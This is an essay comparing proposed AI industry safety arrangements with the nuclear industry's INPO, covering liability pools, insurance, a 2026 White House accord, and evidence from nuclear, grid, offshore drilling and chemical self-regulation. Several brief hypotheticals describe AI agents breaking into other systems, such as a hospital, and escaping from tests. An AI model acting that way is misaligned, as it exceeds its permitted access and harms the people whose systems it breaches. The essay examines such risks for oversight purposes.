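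A shared pool like the one in the Price-Anderson Act could also give developers a reason to help one another. In the earlier example, a warning cost an AI developer $10 million and cut the chance of an accident at a rival by 1 percentage point. The developer would save money by sending it only if the accident would cost it more than $1 billion, but its net loss from the accident was $500 million. If the law also made it contribute more than $500 million towards the rival's damages, it would gain by sending the warning.

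A pool that made every developer pay for an accident could also have a bad effect, since they would all benefit if nobody found out which system had caused it. Nuclear operators have little chance of hiding a serious accident, but an attack by an AI agent may be hard to trace. A pool would therefore work better alongside a legal duty to report incidents.

Legislators would also have to decide who is liable. Suppose a bank gives an AI agent too much access to its computers, and the agent uses a flaw in another company's software to break into a hospital. The hospital might blame the bank, the AI's developer or the software company, and years of litigation could follow. The Price-Anderson Act avoids such disputes by making a nuclear plant's operator responsible for all the damage. A similar rule for AI would probably make the developer responsible. Kierans and colleagues argue that developers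 should be liable for harm their systems later cause, even through misuse, because nuclear operators remain liable for harm by outsiders if their security was inadequate. Developers would object that they can't supervise every customer, and for open-weight models that would be hard to answer.

An AI insurer would also need to know which developers were careful. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited judges nuclear operators partly by INPO's evaluations. Without similar reports, an AI insurer would have to rely on what developers told it, and might charge careful and careless companies nearly the same. Insurance could therefore make inspections more effective but could not replace them.

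Developers also have less reason to accept such a scheme than nuclear companies did. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited nuclear companies' liability, partly because private companies were afraid to enter the business while they faced potentially enormous claims. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar limit could persuade AI developers to adopt strict safety standards. But AI developers are already spending vast sums without one, so the government has less to offer them.

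### Boards, customers and courts

An institute for AI could complain to a developer's board, as INPO can, but the effect would depend on who controlled the company. Philadelphia Electric's chairman lost his job after INPO criticised him. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so its directors could not easily remove him. A letter to the board might still persuade him, but it would not threaten his position in the same way.

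Customers could put more pressure on AI developers than they ever did on nuclear operators, because they can switch to a rival. A large customer could refuse to buy from any developer that had failed an outside inspection, but only if it knew the result. If an AI institute kept its grades confidential, as INPO does, customers wouldn't have that information. The institute could instead publish whether a developer had fixed its most serious problems by the deadline, and keep the details private. Developers would then argue harder over what counted as serious, and their staff might talk less freely to inspectors.

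Courts can also hold a company liable for ignoring good practice, even if no law required it. Kierans and colleagues cite an American case from 1932 about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio would have cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a court might decide that a developer should have checked whether its hacking tests could reach the internet, even if its rivals did not check.

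Written criteria from an AI institute would strengthen such a case, because a victim could show that the industry recommended the precaution. INPO tells its members to avoid bringing its documents into litigation. An AI institute that wanted courts to reinforce its standards would have to publish them, though it could still keep its inspection reports private.

A private institute can inspect only companies that let it in, as INPO has found with nuclear start-ups. State laws that require outside audits, such as Illinois's, could reach a developer that refused to join. But an audit alone does not make a company improve. Peach Bottom's managers had plenty of accurate criticism and still did not fix the plant's problems. An audit law would help most if the state could order a company to correct what the auditor found, or if customers and insurers could see that the company had not done so.

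### The White House Accord

The nearest thing that AI developers have to a common commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four commitments. Each company is to:

- monitor what its models can do and make sure they do not break into other systems;
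- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too; and
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive their reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The fourth commitment would give an auditor direct access to the board, which is one of INPO's most useful ways to make a company improve. It could prevent a repeat of 1986, when Pate had to send his complaint to the executive he was complaining about. But each committee would hear only about its own company, so no director would learn that a rival had solved the same problem.

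The accord also doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards exist, each company can choose an auditor and agree with it on what to check. Victor complains in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that Amodei's embedded evaluators lack the independence they need, and an auditor that a company selects and pays could have the same problem.

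On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set some dates, which CNA (2026) reports.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

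These dates are useful because outsiders can check whether companies meet some of them, such as the end-of-December deadline for hiring an auditor. The January standards are harder to assess because they are internal. Six companies could set six different minimums, including very low ones, and all meet the deadline.

The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, so a signatory that misses a date does not break the law. Trump calls the accord "morally binding". He could criticise a company that fell behind, and so could the other signatories, but the accord gives none of them the power to fine it or stop its work.

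A company that missed a deadline could still suffer indirectly. If it falsely told customers that it was keeping to the accord, a state or the FTC might accuse it of deceiving them, much as California has accused OpenAI of misleading people about its testing. If one of its agents later caused serious damage, the victims' lawyers would point out that its rivals had hired auditors on time. Both consequences would come long after the deadline, and perhaps only after an accident.

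The accord does not cover every important company either. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, so their companies cannot be accused of breaking it.

### Whether government can still threaten

Victor doubts that the American government can still intervene credibly, "no matter who occupies the White House", while Bhardwaj's plan in Live Science depends on public authority. If both are right, a consortium could help willing developers learn but could do little to make the worst ones improve. Peach Bottom is evidence that such authority is needed, since INPO's criticism had little visible effect until the government enforced it.

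Victor's claim is harder to accept in full. Since he wrote his article in September, the FTC has confirmed its investigation of AI developers and California has sued OpenAI. These threats are real but slow, and neither is much like the NRC's order of March 1987. The NRC could close a plant and keep it closed until the company satisfied the agency, whereas California first has to win its case, or at least persuade a judge to act before the trial.

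The federal government could gain stronger powers. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its commitments into law. A developer that expects this might prefer to improve now, to give legislators less reason to be harsh and leave itself less to change later. Companies sometimes plan beyond the current government's term. In KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, an interview about AI that began with car emissions, Victor said he did not expect Trump's weaker fuel-efficiency rules to have a huge effect in the short term, because car makers plan years ahead and do not know how long the rules will last. AI developers may be less patient, because a company that thinks the next year will decide who leads the industry will not worry much about a law that might arrive in three years.

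Victor also told KPBS that INPO began as an informal, non-binding arrangement. AI developers could likewise begin by exchanging warnings, which requires less pressure than making a reluctant company change its management. But INPO had the NRC's backing from the start, and an AI consortium would have no similar backing to protect it from its worst member.

The government could provide some of this pressure without licensing every model. Congress could, for example, let an agency halt one kind of work at one company, such as tests of hacking ability, until an outside engineer confirmed that the company had fixed a specific fault. Bhardwaj doubts that governments have the technical capacity to oversee frontier AI alone, but this power would require less of it because the consortium's inspectors could identify the fault, provided they were willing to report it to the government. INPO already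 reports breaches that an operator fails to disclose, and nuclear operators still admit its inspectors, but they need INPO for their insurance. AI developers could respond to such reporting by refusing to admit inspectors unless the law or an insurer required them to.

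## Evidence that the model makes an industry safer

The public record supports part of Victor's claim that INPO made nuclear power safer. American reactors shut down unexpectedly far less often than they did in 1980, and their workers receive much less radiation. But the NRC also became stricter in those years. Every company running or building a nuclear plant had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so researchers can't compare American plants inside INPO with plants outside it.

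### The record since 1980

When something goes wrong at a reactor, control rods may quickly enter the core and stop the nuclear reaction within seconds, which engineers call a scram. A scram protects the reactor but strains the equipment, and another fault during a scram can turn a small problem into a serious one.

David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, followed 47 American reactors from 1976 to 1991. Their counts give the following averages.

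| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned outages per reactor per year | 7.6 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Unplanned outages that began with a scram, per reactor per year | 5.4 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Average run before an outage of any kind | 26 days | 33 days | 53 days |

Reactors that stayed shut for a whole year lower the figures in the first two rows without being any safer to run. But the average run also doubled in length, so the reactors became more reliable while operating. By the 2010s the average American reactor had fewer than one scram a year.

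Operators' mistakes caused about one outage per reactor per year before 1980, but about one every four and a half years after 1985. Outages caused by equipment failures fell less steeply, as one would expect if training had improved. The industry employed eight times as many training staff in 1989 as in 1979, and the number of full-scale control-room simulators rose from 12 to 71 by 1988. However, outages that investigators traced to neither equipment nor operators did not become rarer, and operators may have caused some of those too.

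Plants also produce more electricity. American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*. By 2010 they had spent three years above 90 per cent of their maximum output, and they have stayed near that level since. Output is mainly a measure of business success, because a plant can run at full output while a dangerous problem develops unseen.

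The combined radiation dose of all workers at an average American reactor fell from about 790 person-rem in 1980 to below 100 by 2010.

The NRC also estimates how likely each past incident was to lead to damage to the reactor's core. It calls an incident a significant precursor if the chance was at least 1 in 1,000. The reactor corrosion at Davis-Besse in 2002 met that definition, and the NRC found no other significant precursor in the next two decades.

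No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, so the risk of a meltdown has very probably fallen, but we cannot tell from this record how far. The industry had one meltdown in roughly its first 500 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) and has had none in about 4,500 since. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 500 per reactor-year, the chance of such a long run without a meltdown would be about 1 in 8,000. The chance would be about 40 per cent if the risk were now 1 in 5,000, and about 90 per cent if it were 1 in 50,000, so the record is consistent with either.

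### Fewer outages at the worst plants

A reactor is more likely to shut down unexpectedly at some times than at others, such as in the first days after a restart. David and colleagues therefore estimated the risk of an unplanned outage at each moment of a run with an equation of this form:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*a* + *bx*)

Here *h*(*t*) is the risk of an unplanned outage after the reactor has been running for a time *t*, and *h*₀(*t*) is the usual pattern of that risk over a run. The term *bx* adjusts for other differences between runs, such as how long ago the plant refuelled and how long its last outage lasted. Each reactor has a different *a* in each of the three periods. If a reactor's *a* falls by 0.7, its risk halves.

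After these adjustments, the average risk was 20 per cent lower in 1980–85 than before the accident, and 49 per cent lower in 1986–91. Risk fell significantly at 27 of the 47 reactors and rose significantly at none. Twelve of the 15 reactors that started with the highest risk improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 that started with the lowest.

David and colleagues say they cannot prove that the reforms caused the plants' improvement, but they give two reasons to think so. Plants usually learn fastest when they are new, yet these improved faster in their second decade, once the reforms had had time to work. The worst plants, where INPO and the NRC would have concentrated their efforts, also improved the most.

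The timing is good evidence against the idea that experience alone made plants safer. The pattern among the worst plants is weaker evidence. If every reactor had halved its risk, the worst would still have had the largest absolute falls, because they started with the highest risk. Risk at Point Beach 1 in Wisconsin, already one of the best reactors, fell by more than 60 per cent, but the reactor had so few outages that the change could have been luck.

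Some of the worst reactors may also have improved only because they had had a bad few years before 1980. David and colleagues reject this explanation because the best reactors should then have gotten worse as their luck ran out, and they did not. But if all reactors were improving, that could have hidden the lucky ones' return to normal.

Not every bad plant improved. Peach Bottom's two reactors ended the period with nearly twice the average risk, although INPO had repeatedly warned their owner.

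Outages are also an imperfect measure of safety. Before 1980, the reactor in the study with the lowest risk of an unplanned outage was Three Mile Island Unit 1, the twin of the one that melted down in 1979. Unit 1 had the same fault in its valve system, so its low outage risk did not mean it was safe.

This study does not separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. The two bodies worked on the same problems in the same years, and the study's summary gives the credit to efforts "led" by the NRC.

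### A simulation of INPO

Camacho's article mentions research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that tried to isolate INPO's effect. This appears to be Khan's 1998 master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations*. Khan built a computer model of how information moves between INPO and the industry, then connected it to an existing model of a company that runs a nuclear plant. Camacho reports that the results showed INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output.

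A simulation like this can show how event reports might prevent shutdowns and which step would matter most. But the amount a plant learns from each report is an assumption, and if that amount is set high, the simulation will show a large benefit from INPO. The simulation therefore makes INPO's benefit plausible but does not measure it.

### What happened when reactors changed hands

From the late 1990s, about half of America's reactors passed from companies with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity on the open market. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety improved after the change, although many people had feared that the new owners would cut corners.

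Hausman compared the change in safety at sold reactors with the change at unsold reactors over the same years. For example, yearly fires might fall from ten to four at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at similar unsold ones. This would suggest that fires would have fallen by two anyway and that the sales account for the other four. The comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed by similar amounts without the sales. She found no significant difference in their safety before the sales.

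The thesis version of her study, Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, gives these results.

| Measure | Estimated change after a sale |
|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and changes in power | 17% lower |
| Fires | 46% lower |
| Serious enforcement actions by the NRC | 35% lower |
| Workers' combined radiation dose | 25% lower |
| Average dose per worker | 18% lower |

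The estimates are not very precise, but even a moderate increase in unsafe events is unlikely. The sold reactors also ran more, so they had more opportunities for something to go wrong. Per unit of electricity generated, the improvements were larger, and the declines in unplanned shutdowns and enforcement actions were statistically significant.

INPO membership alone cannot explain these differences, because both groups belonged to it. The most likely cause is a difference in financial incentives. When a reactor stopped, a company with regulated prices could often charge its customers for replacement electricity, while a company on the open market lost the income. Maintenance that prevents a shutdown may also prevent an accident, so the new owners had a commercial reason to do some of what INPO recommended.

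The study also found that competition did not make operators unsafe, at least by these measures. But Hausman did not study whether it made them share less information with one another. An AI developer has a weaker commercial reason to fix its mistakes, since it doesn't lose a day's sales when one of its agents escapes from a test.

### What else could have made plants safer

NRC regulation is the most obvious alternative explanation for any safety gains after the Three Mile Island accident. After the accident, the NRC required new control-room equipment and more training, and it inspected plants more often. From 1984 it required operators to report every event that triggered certain safety systems. In the late 1980s it kept several plants shut for years. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as the start of a sudden and permanent increase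 in NRC regulation.

They add that state and local utility commissions became more willing to stop companies from passing operating costs on to customers, so a badly run plant cost its owner more even before electricity markets opened to competition. David and colleagues estimated that the 27 reactors whose risk fell significantly were saving $48 million a year on replacement electricity by the end of their study. The reactors' owners might have wanted those savings even without INPO.

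Consolidation may have helped too. Hausman cites a newspaper report that Entergy, which bought several reactors, flew a specialist and his equipment between them to repair a generator. Entergy did not need INPO to share that skill among its plants. A company with only one plant can't do this, so the benefit depends on how many plants each owner has.

Experience is probably the weakest rival explanation, because of the late acceleration that David and colleagues found. It also overlaps with INPO's work, since a plant can learn from its own mistakes without help but needs some way to hear about mistakes at other plants.

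INPO has therefore probably made nuclear power safer, though the size of the effect is unknown. It sent useful warnings, sometimes before the NRC did, and it inspected things that the NRC did not. Executives believed that it mattered. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant, and knew less about its coal plants. He attributed INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives. His account helps explain how INPO gets executives' attention, but people whose companies have paid for INPO for decades have some reason to think well of it.

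### The comparison nobody outside INPO can make

David and colleagues took their outage data from a public NRC report, and Hausman also used public NRC data. Whether INPO's work made the difference is a separate question that researchers could answer with INPO's own records, but INPO keeps those confidential.

The dates and results of INPO's early inspections could help test whether INPO made plants safer. In March 1980 INPO had only two of the six teams it wanted, so some plants must have waited much longer than others for a first visit. If plants improved soon after their visits, whenever those took place, INPO would deserve more of the credit. If all plants improved together regardless of when INPO came, the NRC's rules or the general alarm after the accident would be a better explanation. The test would mislead if INPOchose the early plants because they were already improving.

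A researcher could also compare plants that had carried out a recommendation with plants that had not, and see which later had the failure it was meant to prevent. Outsiders cannot do this either, because they don't have the recommendations or INPO's assessments of how plants responded.

INPO could let researchers study old records with the plants' names removed. Letting a statistician study a plant's grade from 1985 would probably not make people less frank today. Without this kind of access, the public has to judge INPO by results that also reflect the NRC's work.

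### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

The most serious American failure since INPO's founding happened at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant whose near miss in 1977 had foreshadowed Three Mile Island. Workers inspected the reactor's steel lid in February 2002 and soon afterwards found that acid had eaten a hole in it about the size of an American football. Only a layer of stainless steel as thin as a pencil was holding back the radioactive coolant, according to *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* (Sullivan, 2011).

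The coolant in this kind of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Some coolant had leaked through a crack in a nozzle on top of the reactor. The water evaporated, and over several years the acid left behind ate through more than six inches of ordinary steel.

The plant's operator, FirstEnergy, had plenty of warning.

- In 1988 the NRC told operators of such reactors to look for leaks of boric acid, because several plants had found corrosion.
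- In 1991 engineers in France found a cracked nozzle on the lid of a reactor at Bugey.
- From 1999 rust clogged filters inside Davis-Besse's reactor building, and staff kept replacing them without finding where the rust came from.
- In early 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina found a more dangerous kind of nozzle crack, and that August the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year.

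FirstEnergy asked to wait until its next refuelling. Sullivan reports that NRC staff were worried enough to prepare an emergency order shutting the plant, but senior officials held off, partly because they did not want to hurt the plant's finances. The officials and the company agreed on February.

This time Davis-Besse's managers had received lessons from other plants but did not act on them, whereas in 1977 a lesson from Davis-Besse had not reached other plants. The managers knew there was acid on the lid but believed it would do little harm while it was hot and dry. Deposits from older leaks elsewhere on the reactor also made new leaks harder to recognise. FirstEnergy's own investigation later found that managers had put production first and done the minimum to satisfy regulations. Checking the lid properly meant stopping the reactor, so here the commercial motive that Hausman describes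 worked against safety.

INPO inspected plants about every two years, so its teams would have visited while the acid was collecting. The public cannot check how they graded the plant or whether they mentioned the acid. Davis-Besse had scored well on the NRC's public indicators. If INPO also gave it a good grade, its inspectors missed the danger, but if it gave a bad one, its pressure on the plant to improve failed, as it had at Peach Bottom. Anyone copying INPO would want to know which happened, because the two weaknesses have different remedies.

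INPO did respond. It sent operators a report on the hole in 2002, with recommendations, and two years later it published INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004). The document defines safety culture as the values and behaviour that make nuclear safety "the overriding priority", and it names Davis-Besse as a case where a plant had paid this too little attention. Among other things, it tells managers to:

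- investigate anything unusual thoroughly, and look at such oddities together from time to time;
- act cautiously when they do not fully understand a problem;
- avoid relying on a narrow set of performance indicators; and
- have the plant's safety culture assessed periodically.

The advice about unusual events closely fits the case of the clogged filters. By warning about indicators, INPO also in effect admits that a plant can be in trouble even when its indicators are good. INPO's advisers on the document included a former head of the NRC's staff, a specialist from outside the industry and a manager from another FirstEnergy plant.

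The principles are broad, and INPO only encouraged managers to compare them with their own practices. A manager who had convinced himself that dry acid was harmless could have read the principles and agreed with all of them. They would be more useful to an inspector, who could ask to see the source of the rust.

### A global version of INPO

Operators from both sides of the Cold War founded WANO in Moscow in May 1989. WANO copied INPO's exchange of event reports immediately but adopted inspections more slowly. It carried out its first inspection, called a peer review, at Paks in Hungary in 1992, and did not require members to accept reviews until 2006.

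By 2010 WANO had reviewed every commercial nuclear plant in the world at least once, including Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down in March 2011. An earthquake had cut the plant off from the grid, and a tsunami much higher than the plant was designed for then flooded most of its emergency generators.

It would be unfair to expect WANO's inspectors to have predicted the wave, because they assessed how well people ran the plant, and good operation would not have made its sea wall higher. But the accident exposed a gap in the model, since peer reviewers largely took the plant's design and its assumptions about natural disasters for granted. Japan's reactors had also long been known for having few unplanned shutdowns, so the danger was not visible in the usual statistics.

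The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) set up 12 projects in response to the Fukushima accident. It now reviews plants about every four years instead of every six and requires a review before a new reactor starts up. Its reviews also cover some aspects of plant design and preparations for severe accidents. These changes deal with the right problem, and WANO was able to make them across more than 30 countries. It is hard to say whether they work, because accidents like Fukushima are so rare that a drop in their number would be difficult to detect.

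The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) has less power over a bad operator than INPO does, because no single regulator backs it and no insurer requires membership everywhere. Some operators may face a strict regulator, while others may belong to the same government that is supposed to supervise them. WANO shows that rival countries will exchange safety lessons and let one another's engineers into their plants, but not that peer pressure can force a national operator to change when it is determined not to.

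### Electricity grids

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The blackout began when FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and a failed alarm system left control-room staff unaware of it. FirstEnergy was still repairing its Davis-Besse nuclear plant at the time.

Companies that own transmission lines then created what became the North American Transmission Forum, modelled on INPO. Members inspect one another and exchange lessons in confidence. The Forum started inside the organisation that sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid. It became independent in 2010, which let members discuss failures away from the people who could penalise them.

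Grid companies are close to ideal candidates for this model because most have a local monopoly and a failure on one company's lines can black out a neighboring company's customers within minutes.

There has been no cascading blackout of that size in North America since. But in 2007 reliability standards became mandatory in the United States, with possible fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The Forum and the fines began around the same time, as INPO and stricter NRC regulation had, and because reviews are confidential, their effects are equally hard to separate. The grid is encouraging evidence that another industry can set up and sustain such a body, but much weaker evidence that the body prevents blackouts.

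### Offshore drilling

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010, the presidential commission on the spill invited INPO officials to explain how the institute worked. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said that any similar body for oil companies would have to supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported. Morris thought such a body would have led drillers to share lessons about well pressure "long before" the accident.

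In 2011 the commission recommended a safety institute for the offshore drilling industry but doubted that an exact copy of INPO would work. Oil companies competed through technology, and they were also a more varied group than nuclear operators, who ran similar reactors at a limited number of sites. Offshore drilling involved companies of very different sizes and contractors who moved from one well to another, so an inspector would find them harder to compare.

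The commission thought that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, could not credibly run the safety institute because it also lobbied against regulation. That year the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute.

The Center's members have outside auditors check their safety management systems. Federal rules also require offshore operators to have such audits, and the government has approved the Center to accredit the auditors. The Center relies more on auditors than on visiting peers, and it lacks INPO's tradition of grading companies in front of their rivals.

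It publishes some combined safety figures for its members. Outsiders can use these to see whether incidents among members are becoming rarer, but not which companies are responsible or whether members are doing better than drillers that did not join. Major blowouts are also so rare that it would take many years to show that even an excellent programme works.

### The chemical industry's programme without penalties

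The strongest evidence against self-regulation comes from the chemical industry. In December 1984, a poisonous gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, American chemical companies responded to public anger with Responsible Care, a set of codes for protecting health and the environment. Like INPO, it followed a disaster at one company that had damaged the whole industry's reputation.

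Unlike INPO, the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had no explicit penalties and no outside check on whether members followed its codes. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using the emissions that American factories must report to the government. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

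*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) names three ways such a programme can fail. Companies with poor records may join to benefit from the other members' reputation (adverse selection). Companies may make less effort once they have joined because nobody checks (moral hazard). Others may stay out and still benefit from the industry's better reputation (free-riding). Responsible Care seems to have suffered from at least the first two.

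The study does not support the idea that joining the programme made members improve. It also does not prove that the programme made them worse, because companies that expected trouble in reducing their pollution may have been keener to join, and would then have improved slowly anyway.

The result is also a reason for caution about INPO's effect on safety. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said that the chemical industry as a whole was becoming cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Someone who looked only at the industry's total emissions might have credited Responsible Care. King and Lenox could correct that mistake by comparing members with non-members, but nobody can make that comparison for INPO.

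By 2002, Responsible Care had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report found his research with Lenox had directly helped the programme achieve its promise. Their research could help because they could see how individual factories were doing.

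### What separates the stronger cases from the weaker

The table compares the five programmes, with Responsible Care as it was when King and Lenox studied it.

| Programme | Who checks members | What can happen to a member that lags | What outsiders can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | INPO's staff and peers | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums, loss of insurance; the NRC can close the plant | Each plant's outages, doses and reported events, but not its grade |
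| WANO | Peers from other operators | Pressure from other operators; anything more depends on the country | Varies by country; reviews are confidential |
| Transmission Forum | Peers from other grid companies | Pressure from other members; regulators can fine violations of their own standards | Blackouts and public penalties, but not reviews |
| Center for Offshore Safety | Outside auditors | The federal regulator can act separately | Members' combined figures |
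| Responsible Care before its reforms | Mostly the members themselves | No explicit penalty | Each factory's reported emissions |

To work, a programme seems to need someone outside it who can penalise members that refuse to improve. INPO and the Transmission Forum have this, WANO has it only in some countries, and Responsible Care did not have it. King similarly writes that successful programmes rely on pressure from other organisations or the threat of government regulation.

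Industry safety programs also need someone other than the member to check honestly whether it follows the rules. Otherwise a careless company can claim to follow them as easily as a careful one, and the careful company gains nothing from its effort. This probably matters most where membership improves a company's image. INPO had little reason to worry about the worst operators joining for that benefit, since it wanted every operator to join and inspected them all.

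Inspections have to cover the problems that cause accidents. WANO sent competent inspectors to Fukushima Daiichi, but their job was not to question how high a tsunami could be. At Davis-Besse, the danger would have been clear to anyone who asked what was causing the rust. An AI institute could make the same kind of mistake if it tested models thoroughly but ignored how companies ran their tests.

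It also helps if members have little reason to keep secrets from one another. The programmes most similar to INPO developed among companies that had local monopolies or were in different countries. Oil companies compete more, and they chose auditors rather than peers to assess them. AI developers are more like the oil companies in how much they compete.

Five cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially since INPO met nearly all of them. The comparison may also make programmes that keep their results private look better than they are. Responsible Care looks worst partly because the law required factories to publish their emissions, so two researchers could check how members were doing. If INPO, WANO and the Transmission Forum had been as easy to measure, they might have looked much better, or one of them might have looked as bad as Responsible Care.
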